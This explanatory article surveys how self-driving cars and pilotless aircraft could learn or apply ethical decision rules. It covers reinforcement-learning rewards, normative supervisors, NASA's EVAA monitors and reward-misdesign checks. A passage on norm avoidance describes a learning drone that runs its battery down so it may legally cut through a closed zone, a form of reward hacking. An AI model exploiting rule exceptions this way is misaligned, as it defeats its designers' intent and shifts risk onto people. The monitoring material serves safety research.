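# Ethical decision rules learned by reinforcement learning in self-driving cars and autonomous aircraft

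## What it means for a vehicle to learn ethical rules

Self-driving cars and pilotless aircraft have to choose between actions that put different people at risk. A vehicle's ethics module is the part of its software that ranks, limits or overrides actions on ethical grounds. Engineers can write the module's rules by hand, but some researchers propose that the vehicle should learn them through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. In the more ambitious version, the rules keep changing after the vehicle enters service. Most experiments so far have used simulation, and many more concern cars than aircraft.

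Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, argued that better sensors and software will not remove the need for ethical decisions. Even a car with perfect sensing and instant reactions can be hit from behind by a distracted truck driver while it waits at a red light, boxed in by other vehicles. And in some crashes there is a choice about how to crash. In his main example, an oncoming bus veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can go off the bridge, which means a severe crash for one vehicle, or hit the bus head-on, which means a moderate crash for two. It can also try to squeeze past on the right, which works only if the bus corrects its course and otherwise ends worse than the head-on crash. A human driver would improvise, but the car follows logic that somebody wrote months or years earlier. That person has made a moral decision in advance,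 perhaps without noticing.

Goodall wrote the calculation for a trajectory $X$ as

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

where each $x$ is a possible outcome, $P$ is its probability given that trajectory, and $s$ is its severity. The probabilities are the hard part technically. The severity function is the hard part morally, because it has to put death, injury and damaged property on one scale.

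### A cyclist and a crippled aircraft

Crashes like the one on the bridge are rare, and much of the early debate about them borrowed from the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) starts with a much more ordinary situation, in which a car comes up behind a slower cyclist on a two-way road. The car can follow at the cyclist's pace, which annoys the passenger and, if the car follows closely, frightens the cyclist. It can move into the oncoming lane to pass, which puts a third party at risk if there is oncoming traffic. Or it can stay closer to its own lane as it passes, which leaves the cyclist less room.

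People already make choices all day that move risk from one person to another, and they don't always choose well. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) reports clearances measured with a single camera on a bicycle. Drivers left 169 cm on average, but the closest pass was 88 cm, too little room if either the driver or the cyclist wobbled. Even the ordinary passes, in which nobody crashed, moved risk from one person to another.

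The size of the risk also depends on which road user is considered. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) points out that cutting in after an overtake may be safe by the automated car's own estimate while the people in the slower vehicle feel threatened. The planner in that work minimised total traffic risk best when it balanced the risks of all road users, although this slightly increased the risk to the automated car itself.

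*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), a second interview-based study, showed 18 specialists in automated driving a video of a simpler version of the cyclist case. The passenger has a meeting to reach, the cyclist is travelling at half the car's speed, a double yellow line forbids crossing, and the opposite lane is empty. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the traffic rule, but the sample is small and flexibility is easier when the opposite lane is empty. The study also notes that, with or without oncoming traffic, a human driver settles such trade-offs one at a time, whereas the maker of an automated vehicle has to settle them for every vehicle at once. If a setting adds one chance in ten million of a collision to each pass, a billion passes would lead to about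 a hundred more collisions.

Goodall distinguished aircraft from cars because every collision involving an aircraft is catastrophic, while a car can often choose a milder crash. But an aircraft that has lost power and must come down can still choose where to land. In an invented example, a pilotless cargo aircraft can try for the runway, with a 5 per cent chance of falling short and killing ten people in a row of houses. If it heads for a field instead, the aircraft will certainly be lost, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it kills the one person walking there. The field has the lower expected number of deaths, 0.2 against 0.5, but the runway has the lower maximum risk to any individual, 5 per cent against 20. Better sensors would make those percentages more accurate, but they would not determine which comparison should count. Some designs fix an order of priority for emergency landings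 in advance.

In both cases, the software divides risk among people who have not agreed to the division. The cases differ mainly in urgency. The aircraft is in an emergency that is likely to cause serious harm, while the car is making a routine manoeuvre that is unlikely to cause harm.

### Reinforcement learning, with one cyclist

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment step by step. At each step it observes a state, which in the cyclist case consists of the car's own speed (the car is called the "ego vehicle"), the distance to the bicycle and the position of oncoming traffic. It picks an action, such as following the bicycle, squeezing past or pulling out. It then receives a reward, which is a number, and the state changes. A policy maps states to actions, and training searches for a policy that maximizes the total reward over time.

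"Over time" needs a definition, because an action that pays now may cost later. The usual one is the discounted return,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a designer awards 10 points for getting past the cyclist, subtracts 4 for a close pass, subtracts 1,000 for a collision, and sets $\gamma$ at 0.9. The oncoming traffic will clear in three steps. Squeezing past now scores 10 − 4 = 6. Pulling out at once, with even a 2 per cent chance of a head-on collision, scores roughly −10. Waiting three steps and then passing with plenty of room scores 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3, so the best policy is to wait.

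If the penalty for a close pass drops from 4 to 2, squeezing past earns 8 and becomes the best policy. Squeezing past also becomes the best policy if the penalty stays at 4 but the discount factor falls to 0.8, because waiting is then worth only about 5.1. In this example, the discount factor determines how much room a cyclist gets, even though it looks like a technical setting.

The program does not know these returns when training starts. In one standard method, Q-learning, it keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and after each trial it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

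$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If the estimate for squeezing past is 8, a trial ends with a reward of 6, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the new estimate is 7.8. A table of such estimates is enough for a toy problem, but a real road has far too many states for one. Researchers therefore use neural networks to estimate the values, as the review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) explains. Many methods use two networks, an "actor" that gives the probability of each action and a "critic" that estimates how good the action is.

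A program that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes, such as close passes, to learn that they are penalized. This is one reason training takes place in a simulator.

### Who supplies the rules, and when they stop changing

An ethics module can contain rules that people wrote. Suryana and Rahmani's group built one for the cyclist case. It scores the car's behaviour between 0 and 1 from the standpoints of the driver, the cyclist and the road policymaker, and triggers a new plan when any score falls below a set threshold. The policymaker's score is 1 while the car keeps to its side of the road and falls exponentially as the car moves further over the centre line. With the constant used in the experiment, and distances in metres, a car one metre over the line scores about 0.82. The group chose these curves by hand, drawing on research into how road users react.

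A frozen module learns its rules in training and then stops learning. In the same circumstances, it will treat cyclists the same way five years after its release as it did on the first day. An updating module keeps learning in service, so its treatment of cyclists may change with what the fleet encounters on the road or with how people judge its behavior. Frozen and hand-written modules both stay the same after an inspector tests them, so the test results still apply a month later.

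Approaches to machine ethics also differ in where the rules come from. In *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches to building machines that act as if they were moral agents. *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) describes a top-down design as one in which an ethical theory or a code, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, defines how the system evaluates an action. In a bottom-up design, the system has to discover the standard by exploring courses of action and earning rewards for praiseworthy ones. Hybrids combine the two. Goodall proposed a hybrid for cars in which people agree on broad rules (injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and vulnerable road users come first). A neural network trained on crashes and near-crashes scored by people then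 handles whatever the rules leave open, but it cannot break them.

Reinforcement learning is usually classed as bottom-up, which can be misleading when people write the reward by hand. In the cyclist example, nobody wrote a rule to wait, but somebody chose the 4 in the reward. A policy learned this way is bottom-up in its behaviour but top-down in its values. It becomes more bottom-up only if the reward itself comes from human judgments.

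### For and against learning

The main argument for learning is that designers cannot foresee every situation. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, warned that a machine built on constraints will behave inoffensively only in situations that match its designers' predictions, and freak accidents and new road layouts keep occurring. Hand-written rules can also conflict with each other or with common sense. Goodall noted that a car under a literal ban on harming people could not brake hard to avoid a crash, because hard braking can cause whiplash, and might never leave the driveway. He compared ethics to translation, where programs that learned from examples overtook programs built on experts' rules. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) calls hand-written rewards brittle too and proposes learning from human preferences instead. Vishwanath and Slavkovik, in *Machine Ethics or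 AI Alignment?*, observe that values shift with time and new technology, and a rule fixed at the factory cannot adapt to those changes.

*A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* points out, however, that people can predict what a rule-based machine will do and examine why it did it. A neural network allows little of either, as Goodall said bluntly even though he favoured using learning eventually. A system that learns from drivers may copy what they do in a panic, such as shoving another car into oncoming traffic to save themselves, when we want it to do what they would endorse on reflection. A manufacturer could hide a bias towards its own passengers in the network, and outsiders might find it only in years of crash statistics. Allen and colleagues add that moral education is not very reliable even for human beings. If the system has an updating module, someone must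 also decide when values have changed enough to retrain it, and Vishwanath and Slavkovik leave open who that should be.

Unforeseen situations and clashing rules are reasons for a module to learn, but it may cope with them well enough if it is trained broadly and then frozen. Only changing norms favour a module that updates in service, and even then a manufacturer could retrain the module, test it again and release a new frozen version. The case for continual updating is therefore much narrower than the case for learning, and updating has the added drawback that nobody has fully tested the module's behaviour in its current form.

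### What researchers have built so far

Vishwanath and colleagues give the most systematic picture of the field. They searched seven databases for work on reinforcement learning and machine ethics (the study of ethical behaviour in machines) published before January 2024. The search returned 605 results. They kept 62 for review, then cut these to 48 after checking relevance more closely. The papers cover all kinds of machines and programs, so this is a survey of the method, with little about vehicles in particular.

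Researchers most often build ethics into the reward function. Among the papers that the reviewers sorted by component, 22 changed the reward function and eight changed the policy, including some that changed both. Only a handful changed anything else. The 22 papers are a clear majority of those sorted, but fewer than half of the 48.

Most of the papers did not state which moral theory they followed, so the reviewers had to infer one. They counted a paper as deontological (judging acts by duties) if it encoded rules or social norms, and generally as consequentialist (judging acts by results) if it encoded none. Papers that learned from human evaluations went into a separate group. Because the consequentialist label was partly a default, the totals do not show that researchers preferred one theory. Most of the algorithms also came with no explanation of who had decided what was right. The trend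 has not obviously reversed since, and Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, still describe the turn to reinforcement learning as sidelining the philosophical literature.

The experiments are hard to compare because research teams seldom used the same test setting and generally measured an ethical program against one with no ethics. Such a comparison shows that the ethical part had an effect, but not that it worked better than another approach. Only problems about sharing resources fairly were widely used. Other settings included a version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts is wrong, and a game in which agents must put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at each other. *MoralityGym* (2026) proposes a common benchmark for moral alignment in sequential decisions, such as those a car makes behind a cyclist.

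## Where an ethics module sits in a car or an aircraft

In an automated vehicle, perception software builds a picture of the surroundings, prediction software estimates where nearby people and vehicles are heading, a planner picks a manoeuvre, and a controller moves the wheels or control surfaces to carry it out. Designers can add ethics to this system at several points. They can train ethical behaviour into the planner itself rather than adding a separate part. They can leave ethics out of the planner and add a runtime monitor, which is separate software that watches the vehicle in operation and takes over when the vehicle is about to cross a set boundary. Or they can build a second decision-maker that acts only when an emergency leaves the ordinary planner with no usable plan.

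The module's position determines which decisions it affects. A monitor that intervenes a second before a crash does not affect how much room a car leaves a cyclist on an ordinary pass, because an ordinary pass never triggers it. Ethical rules trained into the planner affect every pass, but an inspector cannot remove them and test them separately.

### Inside the policy

The most common approach in Vishwanath and colleagues' review is to change the reward, which builds the ethics into the policy. The main advantage is that the policy can plan ahead, as the best policy did when it waited behind the cyclist. A filter that checks one action at a time could have blocked the close pass, but it would not have found the better plan.

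The drawback is that nobody can be sure what the policy has learned. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on learning agents that follow norms, Alcaraz (2026) accepts that penalties work well in complex environments. But a designer can't tell from them whether the policy favours some norms over others when they conflict, or whether it would break one deliberately. According to the news site AIhub, designers who use "normative restraining bolts", a method that attaches penalties to violations, have to find the right penalties by trial and error and retrain the policy when a norm changes. A newer version treats each norm as a separate objective to avoid these problems.

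Norms also have exceptions, and a learning system can exploit them. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and likens it to reward hacking, in which a program scores well in a way its designers did not intend. For example, if a delivery drone may cut across a closed zone only when its battery is low, a drone trained to deliver quickly could learn to run its battery down first and then take the shortcut without technically breaking the rule.

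*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) replaces penalties with a constraint on training. The step that improves the policy looks for the highest reward only among policies that satisfy a set of norms written in logic. The method does not yet handle conflicting norms, which is a serious gap for a vehicle in an emergency.

### A supervisor over the policy

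In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues put the norms in a "normative supervisor" separate from the policy. The agent learns its task by reinforcement learning with no ethics in the reward, and the supervisor checks each action before the agent takes it.

At each step, the supervisor translates the situation and the norms in force into a deontic logic, which represents obligations, permissions and prohibitions. A theorem prover then works out which actions the norms forbid. If the policy's chosen action is allowed, the supervisor leaves it unchanged. If the action would break a norm, it substitutes an action that complies, or the least bad one if every available action breaks some norm. The supervisor also records each violation and the conditions in which it happened.

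The logic is "defeasible", which means that a general rule can give way to an exception. In road terms, two of its rules might be

$$r_0:\ \text{double line} \Rightarrow_O \neg\,\text{cross} \qquad\quad r_1:\ \text{lane blocked} \leadsto_O \text{cross}$$

Rule $r_0$ forbids the car from crossing a double line. Rule $r_1$ lifts that prohibition when something blocks the lane, so the car may cross but doesn't have to. A third rule, marked as outranking $r_0$, could require the car to cross to let an ambulance through. The logic also handles duties that arise only after a violation, such as getting back into lane quickly after crossing when it shouldn't have. Neufeld and colleagues argue that learned policies do not easily capture such subtleties.

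They tested the supervisor on Pac-Man. A "vegan" set of norms forbade eating ghosts, a "vegetarian" set allowed Pac-Man to eat one of them, and two other sets made the game harder to win. The group could use the logs to check whether each violation had been unavoidable and write new norms to prevent some of them. But logic is easy to apply in Pac-Man, since the program always has the correct label for each ghost and wall. On a road, other software would first have to determine whether a van with its hazard lights on counts as blocking the lane, and the theorem prover would treat the answer as a fact.

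With the module in this position, people can change the norms by editing the rule book, without retraining the policy. For a vehicle whose ethics should follow changing norms, this is a serious alternative to a module that updates itself, because each edit has an author and a date.

The supervisor's weakness is that it judges actions one at a time. A policy trained without norms may steer into a situation where every remaining action is forbidden, leaving only a choice of the least bad one. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, moved the supervisor into training, where the theorem prover's conclusions determine when to punish the agent. Punishments of any size worked, which removes some of the trial and error. An agent trained this way may learn to avoid such situations, but changing the norms then requires retraining.

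Suryana and Rahmani's hand-written module for the cyclist case sits in a similar place in a car, and it can trigger a new plan even during an ordinary pass. A monitor therefore does not have to be a last resort, as long as someone can define in advance which ordinary manoeuvres are unacceptable.

### NASA's moral compass

NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center has built the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), a system of monitors for aircraft. It grew out of a system for the F-16 fighter that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. At the last possible moment, the fighter system locks the pilot out, pulls the aircraft away and hands control back. NASA credits it with saving 11 pilots.

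Mark Skoog, who led the work on EVAA, explained it in the 2021 Aviation Week podcast *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass*. One of the hosts said that regulators approve flight software by establishing that the same input always produces the same output, and that machine learning lacks this property. That is true of a module that keeps updating. A frozen network normally does give the same output for the same input, but nobody can test all the inputs. NASA's solution covers both cases because it leaves the complicated software untrusted and uses simple, predictable monitors to keep it within bounds.

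A single monitor for every hazard would become as hard to certify as the software it watches, so EVAA has one monitor per hazard. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, add that several simple systems are more robust than one complex system. But separate monitors can demand opposite things. The one for air traffic may turn the aircraft towards rocks while the one for terrain turns it back towards the traffic. EVAA resolves such conflicts as follows:

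1. The mission software flies the aircraft while each monitor watches its own hazard, such as terrain, other aircraft or the edge of permitted airspace.
2. When a monitor predicts that the aircraft will cross its boundary, it requests a manoeuvre.
3. The monitor uses a set of "rules of behavior" to calculate the consequence of not being given control.
4. A component called the moral compass compares these figures and gives control to the monitor with the gravest consequence.
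5. Once the danger has passed, control returns to the mission software.

The moral compass picks the largest of the numbers that the monitors calculate, which involves no moral reasoning. The ethical judgments are in the weights used to calculate those numbers, and EVAA does not learn these weights. Skoog stressed that they are supplied by a regulator, or whoever has authority over the place where the aircraft flies, and are not fixed by the architecture. The rules can therefore differ between open country and a city where noise and privacy matter. NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* gives the order of priority as people first, then property, then the mission. In some circumstances the software may let an unpiloted aircraft be destroyed to avoid a piloted one.

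An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose a cargo drone is flying beside an empty hillside when a light aircraft carrying two people approaches. Each monitor multiplies the probability of a harm by that harm's weight, and the regulator has set the weights at 1,000 for each death, 20 for the loss of the drone and 2 for entering closed airspace.

| Monitor | If it does not get control | Calculation | Consequence |
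|---|---|---|---|
| Air collision | 2% chance of killing two people | 0.02 × 2 × 1,000 | 40 |
| Ground collision | 90% chance of losing the drone | 0.9 × 20 | 18 |
| Airspace boundary | Certain entry into closed airspace | 1 × 2 | 2 |

The air-collision monitor gets control and turns the drone away from the light aircraft, probably into the hill. If the regulator had given the drone a weight of 50 in the same software, the ground-collision monitor would have scored 45 and taken control. Two people would then have faced a 2 per cent chance of death to save the operator's drone.

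With weights of this kind, enough property can outweigh a small chance of death, so they do not guarantee NASA's order of priority. A strict ranking would guarantee it, but a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone would then count for more than the certain loss of the aircraft. Somebody has to choose between these two kinds of rule before setting any weights.

Picking the largest number may also select a manoeuvre that avoids one monitor's hazard but makes another hazard worse. Perhaps a left turn would have avoided both the aircraft and the hill. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* shows a later version of the design that also ranks "non-viable maneuvers" by consequence, apparently to keep a manoeuvre that avoids one accident from causing another.

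### Which part could learn

A learned module could replace several parts of EVAA. The obvious candidate is the mission software, which the monitors already treat as untrusted. NASA's summary of the project describes such a design, in which deterministic systems hold the higher authority so that the machine-learning parts can be certified to a lower level. A network could also estimate the probabilities in the table, such as the 2 per cent chance of a fatal collision, but neither change would make the system's ethics learned.

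For that, the learned module would have to replace the weights. A preference model, trained on people's comparisons of outcomes, could supply the 1,000, the 20 and the 2, or it could score each situation directly. The moral compass would work as before. But a regulator can read three numbers and object to one of them, which is much harder with a neural network. If the module kept updating in service, the weight given to the drone could gradually rise from 20 to 50 without anyone deciding to change it.

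As a middle course, designers can learn the weights from human judgments before deployment, print them as a table and ask the regulator to approve it. The aircraft then carries fixed weights that people can inspect. This gives up some flexibility, because a short table cannot reflect every circumstance that might matter to people, but it keeps the most attractive feature of NASA's design.

### What the flights tested

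EVAA's flight tests began on a small drone in May 2017. Skoog's slides list resolving conflicts between monitors as an accomplishment, with a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle in the drone's way, but they give no success rates. The team planned to use a larger drone next, but the pandemic stopped the flights and they moved to simulators. NASA reports that in simulation the system avoided mid-air collisions at a rate well above the standards then under consideration for small unmanned aircraft. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) adds that EVAA could resolve conflicts between simultaneous hazards in complex situations, in ways that could exceed human capabilities.

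NASA then tested a version of the software in larger aircraft. *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS* (Baccheschi, Eng et al., 2024) reports 71.7 flight hours over 23 missions between March 2022 and October 2023, using two crewed Sikorsky helicopters. One helicopter acted as the intruder while the other carried the software under test. The final series included 33 encounters for a collision-avoidance program and 34 for a route planner. The team also tested the ground-collision monitor using the surface of Long Island Sound and a virtual wall 3,000 feet high as obstacles.

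According to Aerospace America, the helicopters also had a "safety wrapper" in Sikorsky's own software that blocked any command that would have flown them into the ocean or outside their physical limits. The wrapper applied the same principle of putting trusted software around untrusted software, one layer further out.

The tests went well, and most encounters matched the earlier simulations. But only one algorithm was active at a time, so the moral compass had no competing demands to choose between. Baccheschi and colleagues list running several safety monitors together as future research. The helicopter flights are good evidence that the software can run different programs and use them to control a real aircraft. The evidence that it chooses well between hazards still comes from the 2017 drone flights and the simulators.

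### A decision-maker for emergencies

EVAA's monitors run continuously. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, instead describes an agent for unmanned aircraft that reasons about ethics only when none of its ordinary plans applies or one it tried has failed. The design treats these plans as ethical because engineers have already verified them against the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for aircraft. When the plans fail or don't apply, the agent gets new options from a separate planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the agent picks the least unethical.

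Dennis and colleagues contrast this with the ethical governor that Ronald Arkin and his colleagues proposed for military unmanned aircraft. The governor evaluates a plan before the aircraft carries it out and blocks it if it is unethical. That works as long as some acceptable plan remains. An aircraft with failing engines cannot wait for one, so they let the agent violate an ethical concern when all the alternatives are at least as bad.

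The agent compares two plans by the gravest concern each might violate, and prefers the plan whose gravest concern has the lower rank. If these ranks are equal, it works down the ranks until one plan has fewer violations. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. Damage to itself has rank 1, hitting airport equipment rank 2, hitting a person rank 3 and hitting a manned aircraft rank 4. Going straight on risks hitting a manned aircraft crossing ahead, turning right risks hitting a staff member, and turning left risks hitting the runway lights. Both turns could also damage the aircraft. The agent turns left because the gravest concern that plan might violate has rank 2, the lowest of the three.

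In another scenario, an intruder flies straight at the aircraft. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder does not get out of the way. The agent can then break the rule by turning left, make an emergency landing, or return to base. It turns left, the intruder matches the turn, and the agent then returns to base. Returning to base still risks a collision with an aircraft, but an emergency landing carries that risk and two others.

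Ranks make these choices easy to follow, but they ignore probabilities and numbers of people. The cargo aircraft without power must choose between the runway beyond the houses and the field with the walker. The agent's general order puts people first, then animals, the aircraft itself and other property. Both plans risk killing people and wrecking the aircraft, so those concerns cancel out. Only the runway plan also risks damaging houses, so the agent would choose the field. It would make the same choice if the chance of falling short of the runway were one in a million, provided that the planner listed it as a risk.

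Parts of the design can be proved correct, which is its strength. Dennis and colleagues applied model checking, in which a program explores every state a system can reach, to the intruder scenario. They let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment and verified four properties, one for each concern. Together, these properties show that if the agent's chosen plan violates a concern, every other untried plan violates one at least as serious. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

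The proof covers the choice between plans and assumes that the labels are correct. The planners in the prototype were hard-coded for each scenario. If a real planner failed to notice the member of staff, the agent would make a terrible decision that was still provably correct. Dennis and colleagues leave open whether the method scales. They also assume that the aircraft is in only one context at a time, such as take-off or cruise, and that each context has its own ranking of concerns. If two contexts overlap, the agent may be unable to compare concerns from one with concerns from the other. A learned preference model might help with such comparisons, but the proof would then also depend on the model's output.

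### Orders of priority for aircraft

Michael Fisher gave the aviation magazine FLYING a simpler ranking in *How Will Self-Flying Aircraft Make Ethical Choices?*: save human life first, then animal life, then property. In his example, a malfunctioning aircraft can land in a car park beside a school, in a field full of animals or on an empty road, and it picks the road. The magazine points out that a school bus might suddenly appear there. If one did, the aircraft would have to notice it in time and apply the same ranking again.

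Dubot's *Integrating civil unmanned aircraft operating autonomously in non-segregated airspace* gives a longer list, with eight rules for civil drones that share the sky with other traffic. The rules are partly modelled on Asimov's laws. The first forbids the aircraft to injure people, or to let them come to harm when it has the means to prevent it. The second requires it to stay in contact with authorized people and obey them unless this conflicts with the first rule. The third requires it to protect itself and other property unless this conflicts with the first two. An air traffic controller could therefore order a drone to ditch, as long as nobody would get hurt.

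The fourth rule requires the aircraft to behave predictably by following its route or a preprogrammed alternative, unless the route and all the alternatives conflict with the first three rules. The other rules require it to follow the priority rules of the airspace, identify itself honestly, avoid degrading the air traffic system and keep a complete record of its actions.

Dubot concedes that the exceptions to the fourth rule permit unpredictable behaviour. These exceptions apply in emergencies, when nearby pilots and controllers most need to know what the drone will do next. Designers could reduce the problem by freezing the module and publishing what it does in each kind of emergency. If the module kept updating, the published description would go out of date.

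### Designing the choice away

Some engineers think this attention to terrible choices is misplaced. Luuk van Dijk, the founder of Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control systems, told FLYING that nobody should build a system that has to choose whom to kill every time it lands. A machine can keep a plan ready in case something goes wrong, whereas a human pilot has to notice the problem, go through a checklist and think of options. If an aircraft always stays within reach of an empty field, it will seldom have to choose between coming down on a school or a road.

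This is a good argument for planning ahead, but doing so moves the ethical decision earlier. Staying within reach of empty fields means longer routes, which may expose different people to the noise and the remaining risk. Somebody still has to decide how large a detour a small reduction in risk is worth. This is the same kind of trade-off as with the cyclist, and it comes up on every flight.

Jonathan Lovegren, head of autonomy at the air-taxi company Wisk Aero, told the magazine that early automated air taxis would not contain a "mysterious" neural network that watches other aircraft and learns from them. Wisk was developing deterministic, rule-based software, much like an ordinary autopilot, and using US pilot-training standards as a guide to the functions it had to cover. A person on the ground would monitor each flight and direct where it was going, while the aircraft dealt with failures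 and other immediate dangers by itself. That person can therefore make many of the slower judgments, while Wisk's engineers decide in advance what the software does when it has only seconds to respond.

Both men thought cars were the harder problem. A child can run into the road after a ball, whereas most other people in the sky are professionals. A car has to distinguish between rocks, dogs and pedestrians, and it has few directions to swerve. Van Dijk said an aircraft can avoid anything it detects unless it is sure it should land on it, so situations in which it must choose whom to harm arise less naturally.

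A car can usually brake to a stop, which gives a monitor over its planner a fairly safe default, though a distracted truck driver could still hit the car from behind. Most aircraft have to keep moving to stay up, so a monitor that rejects one manoeuvre must have another ready. However, an aircraft with nobody aboard can be sacrificed, as NASA's rules allow, while a car or an air taxi with passengers cannot be sacrificed on the same terms.

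These differences favour different positions for the module. A car makes small ethical trade-offs all day, in more varieties than anyone can list, so there is reason to train ethics into its policy and add a monitor for the worst cases. Aircraft emergencies are rarer and fall into types that pilots already rehearse, so ranked plans and hand-set weights can handle more of them. Crowded skies would make an aircraft's choices more like a car's. FLYING describes a scenario in Los Angeles in 2040, with hundreds of small aircraft flying close together. An alarm warns one of them of a collision, and every change of course leads towards somebody else.

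## Writing ethical aims as a reward

Suppose a designer builds ethics into the reward by giving a car 1 point for each minute it saves and taking away 1,000 for each injury it causes. A manoeuvre that saves one minute and adds a probability $p$ of an injury changes the expected total by

$$1 - 1{,}000\,p$$

which is positive as long as $p$ is below 1 in 1,000. The best policy therefore accepts a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 for each minute saved, and up to 1 in 100 for ten minutes. A fleet that saved a million minutes at that limit would injure about a thousand people.

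The designer may have picked 1,000 because it looked large, but the number still sets how many minutes count as much as one injury. Every other weight in the sum sets a similar trade-off. Only the ratios matter, so a car with 10 points per minute and a penalty of 10,000 per injury would drive in exactly the same way. Any outcome the designer leaves out has a weight of zero. If no term covers the cyclist's fear, the policy can frighten cyclists without losing any reward.

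Published rewards vary a great deal, and the size of a penalty means little unless we know what the car can gain by risking it. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) suggests a penalty of about 3,000 for a collision. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which deals with intersections, deducts 50 for a collision and gives 100 for reaching the goal. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It deducts the same 15 for running off the road, although it also puts a separate limit on risk.

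### The parked-car test

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks for finding mistakes in a reward before training a policy on it. They applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of these closely, mostly by writing to the people who designed the rewards.

One way to check a reward is to see whether it ranks two trips the way people would. In one trip the car crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Nobody would choose the crash, but seven of the nine rewards described in enough detail to calculate scored it higher. This can happen when the car earns more points for the first half of the trip than it loses for crashing, or when it loses points for standing still.

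The most revealing check adds a successful trip and asks how likely success must be before driving is exactly as good as staying parked. If $G$ is the total reward for a trip, the answer is the $p$ that solves

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

For a trip of length $d$, that probability corresponds to one collision every

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) d$$

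kilometres. The fraction counts the successful trips per crash, and the half is there because the crashed car covered half the distance.

Ignoring smaller terms, the intersection reward gives a car 100 points for completing its trip and subtracts 50 for a crash. If a parked car scores zero, the break-even point is $0 = 100p - 50(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of completing the trip. This gives $p = 1/3$, so driving scores the same as staying parked even if the car crashes in two of every three attempts. If crashes happen halfway through the trip on average, that is one collision per trip length driven.

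Knox and colleagues compared the crash rates that the nine rewards allowed with those of American drivers. Even the strictest reward allowed a policy to crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where road standards don't apply. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but the gap is so large that the comparison would hold even if the estimate were far off.

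The penalty for a collision must be enormous to pass this test. Suppose a 10-kilometre trip is worth 100 points and a regulator will accept one collision per 500,000 kilometres. The penalty then has to be about 5 million points. The usual objection is that such a penalty would prevent learning, because the car crashes so often early in training that the algorithm would settle on never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a small penalty that rises to its full value as the driving improves. They left it to later work to show that this succeeds in practice.

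Designers seldom choose these reward weights to reflect how bad one outcome is relative to another. All eight teams that described their method to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. They therefore settled on a collision penalty that made training work with one algorithm in one simulator.

Another common fault is to reward the designer's idea of good driving instead of its results. At least 13 of the 19 papers did this, for instance by penalising lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Such hints, known as reward shaping, speed up training, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still lists heading alignment among the reward terms in use. Some shaping methods provably leave the best policy unchanged, but they require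 the designer to write down the true reward separately, which none of the closely studied papers with shaping had done.

The remaining checks are for loopholes, such as driving in circles to collect points for progress, and for outcomes that the reward omits or counts twice. For example, a reward that subtracts both a collision penalty and the repair bill counts the same damage twice. The last check is whether the designers have described the whole problem, including the discount factor and what ends a trial, as only one of the ten papers did.

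### The cyclist under three rules

These checks can show that a weight is badly wrong, but even with corrected weights, a summed reward still trades injuries against minutes of travel time. A designer who objects to that can rank the aims in a strict order of priority, so that a lower aim only breaks ties between plans that are equal on all the higher ones. The designer can also keep a separate reward for each aim, as a vector, and postpone comparing the aims.

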